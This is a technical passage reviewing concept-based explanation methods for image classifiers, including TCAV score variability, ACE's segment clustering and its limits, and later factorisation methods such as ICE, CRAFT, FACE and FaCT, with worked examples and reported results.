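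Another remedy is to adjust the directions after finding them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of "beard" and "necktie", whose CAVs are similar in a dataset of celebrity photographs because both often occur in pictures of men. The paper's method moves the CAVs closer to right angles with each other and is meant to keep each one representing its concept. Kim and colleagues had expected related concepts to have similar CAVs, and saw relative CAVs as a way to use this similarity.

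*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the listed concepts and the class labels at once, and reports how much remains unexplained. When two concepts overlap, it assigns the shared variation to the one that contributes more.

They tested this on a skin-cancer classifier whose training pictures did not contain a certain artefact, a microscope lens. They added the lens to test pictures, more often to those of melanomas than to those of other classes. The network's early layers encoded the lens, but the later layers filtered it out. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strongly the lens was correlated with melanoma, while scores based on CAVs stayed high.

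The network can't have learned the lens as a sign of melanoma, but the correct answer may not be exactly zero, because a network can react to something absent from its training data. ICON measures a concept's share of the variation in a layer, which shows how prominent the concept is there, while TCAV measures whether the concept raises or lowers the score of a class.

### Variation between runs

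Each new set of random pictures gives a slightly different CAV. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures. Their experiments with images, text and tabular data supported this result.

In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, and they warn that one run might give 0.7 and the next 0.5. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of such an image's sensitivity, and if the true sensitivity is exactly zero, adding more random pictures won't make the sign stable. Many images can flip together because they all share one CAV.

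Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the scores from several runs, each with a modest number of random pictures. Using all the pictures for one CAV is better for someone who needs a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from a network.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting the pictures even for scores, because each smaller set gives a noisier CAV and pulls the average towards 0.5. They replace the yes-or-no vote of each image with a gradual one:

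vote = Φ(S(x)/τ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the image's sensitivity due to the random choice of pictures, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An image with a sensitivity of zero contributes 0.5. If τ were 0.1 for all five zebra images in the earlier example, they would contribute 1.00, 0.54, 0.98, 0.69 and 0.00, and the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.64.

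The two recommendations are compatible, since averaging helps the original score and the gradual vote makes averaging less necessary. On a dataset of bird photographs, the new scores ranked concepts almost exactly as the old ones did, so the main gain is that a single score is more reliable. The image with a sensitivity of −3.0 still has only one vote. Schnoor and colleagues also note that smoothing can't remove confounding.

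### The choice of comparison pictures and layer

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept activation vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the kind of pictures used as non-examples, which is a rather arbitrary choice.

Nicolson and colleagues tested concept activation vectors (CAVs) for medical signs in a melanoma classifier. With random skin pictures as non-examples, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. Using pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60–75%, but signs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, then often had the most similar CAVs, probably because they shared the same non-examples. The TCAV scores looked medically sensible and agreed across many layers, but the researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores.

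The result also depends on the layer tested. In the network for coloured shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on one class when tested in one layer and a negative influence when tested in the next, although the linear classifiers were over 93% accurate in both. Nicolson and colleagues also compared results across the layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 16 concepts and 6 classes. In 14% of cases, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the majority. The researchers suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

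A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears, because each position in a map has its own coordinates. This can be useful when position is part of what defines a class. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs trained on stripes on the left had high scores, while those trained on stripes on the right often scored no higher than random CAVs.

TCAV fails in a layer with no non-linear step after it, such as the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. After such a layer, the class score is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every image. Each CAV therefore has the same sensitivity for every image, and its score is always exactly 0 or 1.

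## How does ACE find concepts without labels, and what did it report?

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and collected pictures for. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may choose the wrong ones. Someone studying the class "basketball" would probably test the ball, the hoop and the court, but might never think of the players' jerseys. ACE instead takes its candidate concepts from photographs of the class.

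### Three requirements for a concept

Instead of defining "concept", Ghorbani and colleagues list three properties that concepts in an explanation should have:

- Meaningfulness: an example means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings. A patch of stripes can pass, but a single pixel can't.
- Coherency: examples of the concept look alike, and they look different from examples of other concepts.
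- Importance: the network needs the concept to be present in order to classify images of the class correctly.

A peer reviewer of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper called these properties ill-defined, pointing out that "car" is a meaningful concept even though cars can look very different. A method that searches for coherent groups is more likely to return a type of tyre or a patch of paintwork than "car".

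### From photographs to ranked concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, such as "police van", they took 50 random photographs from the training set.

ACE first cuts up the photographs with SLIC, a program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It cuts each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, which gives 145 pieces per photograph and about 7,250 for the class. A large piece may hold most of a door, and a small one may hold a bit of tyre or asphalt. SLIC does not use the classifier and may cut through a wheel. The researchers chose it over more accurate segmentation networks because it is fast and works at any resolution.

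The classifier accepts only pictures of a fixed size, so ACE fills the rest of the rectangle around each piece with grey and stretches the rectangle to that size, ignoring its original proportions. It then runs the result through the network and records the activations in a late layer called mixed_8. The researchers found this layer the best compromise, because earlier layers were better at matching colours and textures and later ones were better at matching objects.

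The distance between two pieces with activations a and b is the ordinary Euclidean distance:

d(a, b) = √Σᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

The k-means algorithm then sorts the pieces into 25 clusters. It starts with 25 centres, assigns each piece to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pieces, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The average cluster has 290 pieces, but ACE keeps only the 40 nearest the centre of each cluster, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 pieces (14%) end up in an explanation.

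ACE also drops clusters that are too rare. A cluster stays if it meets any one of these conditions:

| Photographs that contribute to the cluster | Pieces in the cluster |
|---|---|
| More than 25 of the 50 | Any number |
| More than 12 of the 50 | More than 50 |
| Any number | More than 100 |

The cluster sizes must be from before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 pieces. For the police van, ACE keeps the asphalt cluster because asphalt appears in almost every photograph. If only one photograph shows grass, its many similar pieces may form a cluster, but ACE will normally discard that cluster as too small.

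Finally, ACE uses the pieces in each remaining cluster as the example pictures for TCAV and ranks the clusters by their scores. The ranking separates the tyres and the police logo, which matter to the class, from the asphalt, which doesn't.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

To test coherency, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked them to pick the image that did not belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. People answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the Broden questions correctly, while guessing would give 17%. The results show that people could easily see what the pieces in ACE's clusters had in common. They don't show which concepts are more coherent, because the difference is only 0.3 of a question per person and both scores are close to the maximum.

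To test whether the concepts were meaningful, the researchers showed 30 people four pieces from one concept beside four random pieces from the same class, and asked which set was more meaningful. People chose the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But four similar pieces look more orderly than four unrelated ones, so people could have chosen correctly without knowing what the pieces had in common.

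The participants also had to describe their choice in one word, which is a harder test. On average, about 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions were one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They had evidently all seen the same thing in the pictures, but the two names describe different network behavior, since a network that responds to faces might ignore a person seen from behind.

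### Removing and adding concepts

The researchers tested the concepts' importance on 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes. They cut up each image as before and assigned every piece to the concept with the most similar examples. They then either removed whole concepts from the images or added them, starting with the highest TCAV score.

Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. With only the top five added, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy.

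But five concepts may cover a large part of a picture, and if they cover most of the van, it's no surprise that the network fails without them. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore argue that accuracy should be plotted against the share of pixels removed. When they did this for a ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell less steeply with ACE's concepts than with MCD's. The comparison somewhat favours MCD, which ranked the concepts separately for each picture, while ACE has only one ranking for the whole class.

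Another difficulty is that something has to fill the hole left by removing part of a picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in ImageNet pictures and found that a ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions, even when they removed the least relevant squares first. It began to label the pictures as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. With a quarter of the picture covered, most of its predictions had little to do with the original content. Using other fill colours or removing irregular pieces led to similar conclusions.

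Some of the 80% loss may therefore come from the holes rather than the missing concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted the results of removing concepts in random and reverse order. Those removals leave holes too, so the differences between the curves are better evidence for the ranking than the 80% figure.

A mask's outline can also help the network identify the object it covers. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that this kept accuracy higher than expected for classes such as sunglasses under grey or black masks. With black masks, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

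Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, avoided leaving holes in the picture by removing concepts from a layer's activations instead. Their deletion score is the average loss of accuracy as they remove concepts one by one, and their insertion score is the average accuracy as they add concepts back. On ImageNet, ACE scored 0.510 for deletion and 0.691 for insertion. Three later methods scored above 0.9 for insertion, but one of them scored 0.484 for deletion, slightly below ACE. These measures were designed for methods that rebuild a layer's activations from concepts, which ACE doesn't do, so they may understate how well ACE works.

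### Stitching pieces together

In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues placed pieces from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. They made 100 such images per class and ran them through the network. The network classified more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 of the classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. The paper gives the chance level as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%.

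Zebra skin, pieces of lionfish and the pattern of a king snake were each enough for the network to recognize the animal without its overall shape. The researchers cite consistent earlier findings that networks of this kind rely heavily on texture and can classify many pictures from small local patches.

Even so, chance is a weak standard because all the pieces come from pictures of the right class. A fairer comparison would be images stitched from that class's least important concepts. The pieces also come from the network's own training images, which may make them easier to recognise than pieces of new photographs. And some stitched images may contain substantial parts of the object, because ACE uses large pieces as well as small ones.

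### Jerseys and basketballs

In the best-known result, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so a network trained on these images could learn to use jerseys to recognize basketball. The network also classified stitched images of jerseys as "basketball", which supports this interpretation.

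A TCAV score ignores the size of a concept's effect, so a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean that the concept matters more. Jerseys could outrank the ball by raising the class score slightly in nearly every picture, even if the ball raises it a lot in fewer pictures. To find out which matters more, one could remove each from the same photographs and compare the changes in the class score.

Nobody knows for certain what Inception-V3 uses to recognise basketball. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) built networks for which they had a better idea of the answer. They trained one to tell cancerous skin tissue from other tissue, after adding a small red square to the corner of every cancerous image. The network reached 100% accuracy on the test images. ACE found four significant concepts for cancerous tissue,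 one of which was the red square. All four had a TCAV score of 1.0, so the scores didn't distinguish the square from the other concepts, but anyone looking at the image pieces could see that it wasn't tissue.

A second planted error, in which the two classes came from different collections with different staining and scanners, was harder to see. ACE returned one significant concept, and all its pieces came from the same collection. The pattern was hard to recognise by eye, so the researchers confirmed it by listing the source of each piece. Although ACE had isolated the problem, a user who didn't already suspect it might have missed it.

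*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested ACE on artificial images with known concepts and asked 20 people to judge the results. ACE recovered the concepts less well than the paper's own method.

### Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

Ghorbani and colleagues define importance as necessity, but ACE ranks concepts by TCAV score, which measures sensitivity. Their experiments measure necessity and sufficiency, and only for several concepts at once:

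| Property | Question | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Would slightly more of the concept raise the class score? | TCAV score |
| Necessity | Does the network fail without the concept? | Removing concepts |
| Sufficiency | Does the network succeed with the concept alone? | Adding or stitching concepts |

These properties can come apart. Suppose that a network computes its police-van score from two concepts, each of which is either absent (0) or fully present (1):

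score = min(1, logo + blue lights)

If a picture shows both the logo and the other feature, the score is 1. Adding slightly more of either doesn't change the score, so the sensitivity is zero. Removing only the logo doesn't change it either, so the logo isn't necessary, but it is sufficient because it gives a score of 1 on its own. If every police van in the dataset had both features, the logo's TCAV score would be 0, although the network can recognise a van by its logo alone.

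Real class scores have no such fixed limit, but a network can still have several ways to recognise the same class. ACE's ranking would then poorly predict what happens when one concept is missing.

Setting aside the effect of the holes, the removal experiment shows that the top five concepts together are close to necessary for many images, but not that any one of them is. Similarly, the stitched images show that four concepts together are sufficient for some classes.

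### Are cut-out pieces fair inputs?

Inception-V3 was trained on whole photographs, but ACE gives it single pieces, stretched and padded with grey. The method relies on the assumption that the network represents a tyre in much the same way in both cases. Vielhaben and colleagues doubt this because such pieces are unlike any natural picture.

Stretching changes size as well as shape. A piece that covers one eightieth of a photograph is about one ninth as wide, so ACE makes it roughly nine times wider. A piece that covers one fifteenth becomes only about four times wider. This helps ACE group the same thing at different sizes. For example, it put two car windows in one concept even though one was twice as big as the other. But stretching also discards information that the network may use. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of similarity works best for classifiers that handle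 changes of scale and proportion well.

Losing the scale can make the explanations useless for factory inspection. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, point out that a hole in a metal part may be normal at one size and a defect at another. SLIC also tends to cut along edges, which removes an edge's surroundings where they might matter.

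Sauter and colleagues found that their networks treated the outline of the cut-out piece against the grey background as a sign of cancer, so some concepts seemed random and some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class. The problem disappeared when they trained the networks on images with random grey patches, but this doesn't help explain a network that is already trained. Inception-V3 may be less sensitive to outlines than these small networks, which only had to distinguish two classes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also warns that the fill colour can bias ACE's results.

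The comparison pictures may add to the problem. In *ACE*, the documentation for their code, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) tell users to supply sets of randomly selected images from the dataset. These are whole photographs, while the concept examples are enlarged pieces on grey. A linear classifier could partly separate the two by the grey or the blur from enlargement, and the CAV would then partly represent whether an image is a cut-out piece. All of a class's concepts would share this error, so it might not change their ranking much, but it could help a meaningless cluster pass the significance test. Posada-Moreno and colleagues avoid the mismatch by preparing their random examples in the same way as their concept examples.

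### Concepts that are not patches

ACE can find only concepts that fit inside a connected piece of an image. Ghorbani and colleagues say more abstract concepts may be hard to extract automatically. No single piece shows how many wheels a vehicle has, for example, or that the wheels are below the body. For the class "carousel", ACE found the lights, poles and seats as separate concepts and ranked the lights above the seats. It can't tell whether the network also uses the arrangement of these parts in a ring.

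Sauter and colleagues left out one planted error from the earlier study they were following, in which the correct label depended on the tissue at the centre of the image. ACE shows pieces of images without their original positions, so a user could not see that only the centre mattered. The researchers recommend using saliency maps alongside ACE because the maps show location.

Each piece also belongs to only one cluster. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) describe this in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* as a limit on what k-means can express, because an activation may combine several concepts. For example, a piece of white door with part of the police logo has to count as either paintwork or logo. When Fel and colleagues replaced each of a ResNet-50's activations with its nearest cluster centre, the relative error was 0.66, higher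 than for the two other techniques they tried.

### Similar to the network, similar to people

ACE uses distance in the network as a substitute for human judgement of what looks alike. Ghorbani and colleagues base this approach on earlier work that found that distances in the late layers of image classifiers match human judgements of similarity well. Their own tests with people also support this approach, but only for pieces near the centre of a cluster, where agreement should be highest.

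The ACE paper reports that a few concepts looked incoherent, though none was among the top five for any of the 100 classes. It suggests that segmentation or clustering may have gone wrong, or that the network may treat things as similar that people do not. In the second case, a user who discarded the odd cluster as noise would lose accurate information about the network. A user cannot tell from ACE's output which case applies. The reviewer who criticised the three requirements also warned that segmentation programs can extract "garbage", and that nobody can use bad concepts to debug a network.

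ACE also returns concepts that look like duplicates. For one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or k-means divided one concept into three.

### How stable are the results?

Sauter and colleagues found that too many clusters produced duplicate concepts, while too few produced mixed concepts that were hard to interpret. They chose the number by trial and error. This is reasonable, but it brings back some of the human judgement that ACE was meant to remove, since a user may stop adjusting when the concepts look sensible.

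Other settings also vary. The documentation example for Ghorbani and colleagues' code uses GoogLeNet and an earlier layer, mixed4c. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes an interactive tool built on ACE that uses the same layer and 10 clusters by default. An earlier layer should favour colours and textures over objects. Ghorbani and colleagues had suggested that 50 images suffice for ImageNet because the concepts appear so often in each class, but a reviewer of their paper asked whether 50 would be enough for other datasets.

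Fel and colleagues tested whether k-means finds the same concepts in different samples of images. They used ten ImageNet classes and three networks, divided the images into sets of 1,000, and matched the concepts from each set as closely as possible. Lower scores are better on their scale. K-means scored 0.04 to 0.08, while principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, scored 0.38 to 0.43.

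The clustering step is therefore quite stable when it has plenty of images. ACE uses only 50 photographs, though it divides each into many pieces. The test didn't cover the segmentation or the ranking. The ranking is probably less reliable, because TCAV scores can vary from run to run and concepts with nearly equal scores may swap ranks.

Vielhaben and colleagues also analysed the class "police van", using their own method and a ResNet-50. They interpreted the five concepts it found as windows with police markings, markings alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The windows with markings were the most relevant to the class. Police markings and tyres appear in both analyses, but ACE's explanation emphasises the tyres more. The difference could come from the method or the network, since both changed.

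## What replaced the clustering of image segments?

ACE puts each piece of an image in a single cluster, even a piece that shows both white door and part of a police logo. Most later methods instead write the activations of such a piece as a weighted sum of concept directions, for example one for paintwork and one for the logo.

### One equation, several constraints

Running n pieces through a layer with p units gives a matrix A with n rows and p columns. The methods look for two matrices whose product is close to it:

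A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a concept direction, and each row of U holds one piece's weights on those directions. Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that ACE and its main successors all minimize the squared difference between A and UW, but with different constraints on U and W.

Suppose that a layer has only three units and that three pieces of police-van photographs produce these activations:

| Piece | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
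|---|---|---|---|
| White door | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Logo | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Door with logo | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Four techniques would factorise this matrix as follows:

| Technique | Constraint | Directions | Weights for door, logo, both | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | One weight of 1 per piece, the rest 0 | (4, 3, 2), (0, 2, 4) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 10 |
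| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions at right angles | (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) | (2, 2), (2, −2), (4, 0) | 0 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers | (4, 2, 0), (0, 2, 4) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | At most K non-zero weights per piece (here K = 1) | (4, 2, 0), (0, 2, 4), (4, 4, 4) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

K-means has to group the third piece with either the door or the logo, which fit equally well, and the cluster's centre then matches neither of its members. PCA reconstructs everything, but its directions mean roughly "how much of anything" and "door rather than logo", and the logo gets a negative weight. NMF can add concepts but not subtract them, so here it finds the door and the logo, although with real activations many different factorisations may fit about equally well.

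A sparse autoencoder computes the weights with a small network, usually a single layer, and can have more directions than the original layer has units. It needs a third direction for "door with logo" if K = 1, but could find the same solution as NMF if K = 2. Both versions fit the activations perfectly, so we can't tell from the activations alone whether "door with logo" is a separate concept.

Fel and colleagues' tests of k-means and PCA also included NMF. These are the results for the last layer of a ResNet-50:

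| Technique | Relative reconstruction error | Share of weights that are zero | Change between samples of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Fel and colleagues prefer NMF to PCA because it is much more stable and uses fewer concepts per image, while reconstructing nearly as well. Another weakness of PCA is that it picks out variation, so it may miss a dog's head if every picture of a dog shows one.

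### ICE and the way back to a prediction

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced ACE's clustering with NMF. Its method, ICE, runs whole photographs through the network and treats each position in the last convolutional layer as a row of A, so a ResNet-50 gives 49 rows per photograph. ICE therefore doesn't need ACE's assumption that cut-out pieces are valid inputs. It still analyses one class at a time and measures importance with derivatives, as TCAV does.

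The method is "invertible" because UW has the same form as the original activations, so one can pass it through the rest of the network and see whether the prediction changes. ACE doesn't allow this check because it discards most of the image segments. Zhang and colleagues ran the check on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 200 species of birds, using between 5 and 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved predictions best, NMF came close and clustering did worst. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the real activations with the reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2–5% for PCA and NMF.

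Many networks average the last convolutional layer's output over positions, then compute each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. In these networks, the class score equals the sum of one contribution per concept, plus a constant and a term for what the reconstruction missed. Each concept's contribution is its average weight in the picture multiplied by a fixed importance for the class. Unlike ACE, ICE can therefore explain a single picture as well as a class.

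Zhang and colleagues also asked 157 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts, where guessing would give 20%:

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF did significantly better than clustering only for Inception-V3, and each of the nine groups had about 17 people. The clustering also used positions in the layer instead of ACE's image segments, so the comparison tests k-means more than ACE as a whole.

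### Completeness

A class can have ten concepts with high TCAV scores that still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed measuring how much of the network's accuracy a set of concepts can recover:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

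To calculate completeness, the method measures how closely the activations at each position match each concept direction and sets weak matches to zero. A small trained network turns these scores back into activations, and the classifier's unchanged later layers use them to make a prediction. For example, suppose a classifier for 50 animals is 90% accurate, predictions from the concept scores alone are 79% accurate, and random guessing is 2% accurate. Completeness is then (79 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 0.875.

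Completeness is measured for a set of concepts as a whole. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a picture contains exactly one of two shapes, and each shape appears in half the pictures. Knowing whether one of the shapes is present doesn't help predict the answer, so each shape alone has a completeness of 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1. TCAV could miss both shapes. Adding the first shape raises the network's score for "yes" if the second is absent and lowers it if the second is present, so the TCAV score among the "yes" pictures would be 0.5, the same as for a meaningless direction.

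Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values, which come from game theory. They add the concepts one at a time in every possible order and average how much each one raises completeness. In this example, each shape gets 0.5.

Their method searches for directions that make completeness high, with an extra term that keeps each direction close to a group of similar patches. It drops ACE's clustering and its restriction to one class. In a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, one concept that looked like grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. In the test on artificial pictures where the method did better than ACE, five of 15 shapes determined the labels. People identified all five from the method's patches and three from the patches found by a version of ACE that used squares. However, only eight people tested each method.

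A set of concepts can have high completeness even if the classifier doesn't use them. The small trained network can combine the concept scores in ways the classifier doesn't, and a large enough set of random directions would probably preserve most of the information too. The formula also counts correct labels, so predictions made from the concepts could be as accurate as the classifier's but wrong on different images. ICE's check avoids this last problem by comparing the predictions directly.

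### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, returned to pieces of images, but used random rectangular crops and enlarged them, which avoids grey filling. Modern networks are often trained on such crops. CRAFT uses all the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. NMF then factorises the crops' activations.

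CRAFT drops ACE's filled-in segments and its rule of one concept per piece, but keeps the enlarged pieces and the separate analysis of each class. The CRAFT paper criticises ICE for treating grass at the top and bottom of a picture as different concepts. ICE's factorisation doesn't force this separation, though, because it puts every position into the same matrix and uses the same directions for all of them.

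If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT splits it into smaller concepts by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising them again in an earlier layer. When 37 people without expertise had to find the odd one out among five crops, they succeeded 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the smaller ones. The rise for 36 experts was similar, from 70% to 75%, but not statistically significant.

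CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies the concept weights in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records how the class score varies. A concept's importance, called its total Sobol index, is the share of this variance that would remain on average if all the other concepts stayed fixed. Suppose that two concepts have random multipliers m₁ and m₂, and that

score = 3m₁ + m₂

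The variances are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The indices would be the same for 3m₁ − m₂, so they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

Larger changes can reveal effects that a tiny step misses. In the earlier example, either a logo or blue lights was enough to give a police van its full score, yet the logo's TCAV score was zero. Weakening both at random would show that both matter. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices changed the network's output faster than removing them in order of TCAV scores.

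In the main comparison with ACE, people studied explanations and then predicted a classifier's answers on new images. The scores below are their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations:

| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without heatmaps | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Types of leaf | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

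The middle column is the fairer comparison, because ACE has no heatmaps for single pictures. CRAFT did better than ACE on every task, but on foxes people did worse with either method than with no explanation. CRAFT also changed the pieces, the factorisation and the importance score together, so the results don't show which change helped.

### Keeping the predictions the same

A small reconstruction error can still change the prediction. Suppose a network predicts "police van" rather than "ambulance" when the activation of unit 1 minus six times that of unit 3 is positive. The white door has activations (4, 2, 0), which give 4. The reconstructions (4, 3, 0) and (4, 2, 1) both have a squared error of 1, but the first still gives 4, while the second gives −2 and changes the prediction to "ambulance".

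FACE, the 2025 method by Bhusal and colleagues, therefore adds a second term to NMF:

minimise ½‖A − UW‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the class probabilities computed from the original activations, and q is those computed from the reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more, and λ sets the weight of this term. FACE drops the assumption that nearby activations mean the same thing to the classifier. Like ACE, it finds concepts for one class at a time, and it works only on convolutional networks.

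Bhusal and colleagues tested it on images that the networks had classified correctly, using 25 concepts per class. For ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet-34, they report:

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

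FACE reconstructs the activations worst but does best on the other three measures. Lower is better for divergence, and higher is better for the other two. FACE's advantage in divergence is small here but larger for MobileNetV2, a smaller network, where FACE scored 0.221 and CRAFT 0.400. On another dataset, COCO, the network recognised only 40% of trains from CRAFT's reconstructions but all of them from FACE's.

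The paper also proves a limit on how far predictions can drift, which follows from a standard inequality:

Σ |p − q| ≤ √(2 · KL)

With a divergence of 0.220, the right-hand side is 0.66. This counts any probability that moves between classes twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, so this loose guarantee still allows up to a third of the probability to move on average.

On ImageNet and COCO, a penalty strength λ of 0.00001 was enough to help, while values of 1,000 or more made the explanations less faithful.

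FACE's concepts can differ from those of the other methods. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur. Bhusal and colleagues consider the fur closer to what the network uses. The deletion and insertion scores support this view, but they are based on the network's predictions, which FACE's objective already includes. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people find FACE's concepts easier to understand.

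Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) is still used. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) feeds CRAFT-style concepts into a new classifier, which makes its predictions from a graph of those concepts. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) gives each direction a name, such as "pointy ears", and covers 500 ImageNet classes.

### A classifier built from its concepts

All these methods explain a trained network through an approximation of one of its layers. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, instead built the approximation into the network. They put a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passed only its reconstruction to the later layers, so whatever the autoencoder misses can no longer affect the network's answer.

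The rest of the network consists of B-cos layers, which have no added constants. For any given input x, such a layer multiplies x by a matrix that itself depends on x:

output = M(x) x

Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives the class score as an exact sum of contributions from the concepts. The same calculation traces each concept back to the pixels. In one picture, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" score.

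The autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 are active at each position. All classes share these concepts. FaCT drops ACE's separate concepts for each class, its enlarged image segments and its approximate importance scores. Like ACE, it represents each concept as one direction in a layer.

Concepts shared between classes help to explain mistakes. When the network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both scores. ACE had ranked jerseys first for "basketball", but analysing that class alone can't show whether they also count towards "volleyball".

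An exact sum of contributions doesn't show what would happen if a concept were missing, because removing a concept changes x and so also changes the matrices that determine the other contributions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the effect of removal by deleting concepts. The class score fell faster when they chose the concepts with the largest contributions than when they chose by Sobol indices or gradients. In one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after they deleted only a few concepts, which contributed to every decision.

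Adding the autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points, and the approach worked for convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how consistent a concept is, the researchers used DINOv2, a separate vision model, to compare the regions that activate it, then subtracted the score of a random concept. In one comparison, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 and the network's original channels scored 0.09. Volunteers in a 38-person study also rated the concepts as easier to interpret than the channels. But FaCT explains only networks built this way, so it can't explain an ordinary Inception-V3.

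Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, kept an existing network that detects faked faces. For each of 16 concepts, they learned one direction that detects the concept and another that represents it. ACE and TCAV instead assume that a single direction can do both. When they gave one picture's activations the concept weights of another, the detector's prediction matched its prediction for the second picture 87% of the time. They could also correct 99.8% of the detector's mistakes by adding or removing concepts, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the changes to produce the right prediction.

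### Do two runs find the same concepts?

Sparse autoencoders suit large vision models because they can learn from activations in small batches. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared them with versions of NMF on four large models, including DINO and ConvNeXt. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations better at the same sparsity.

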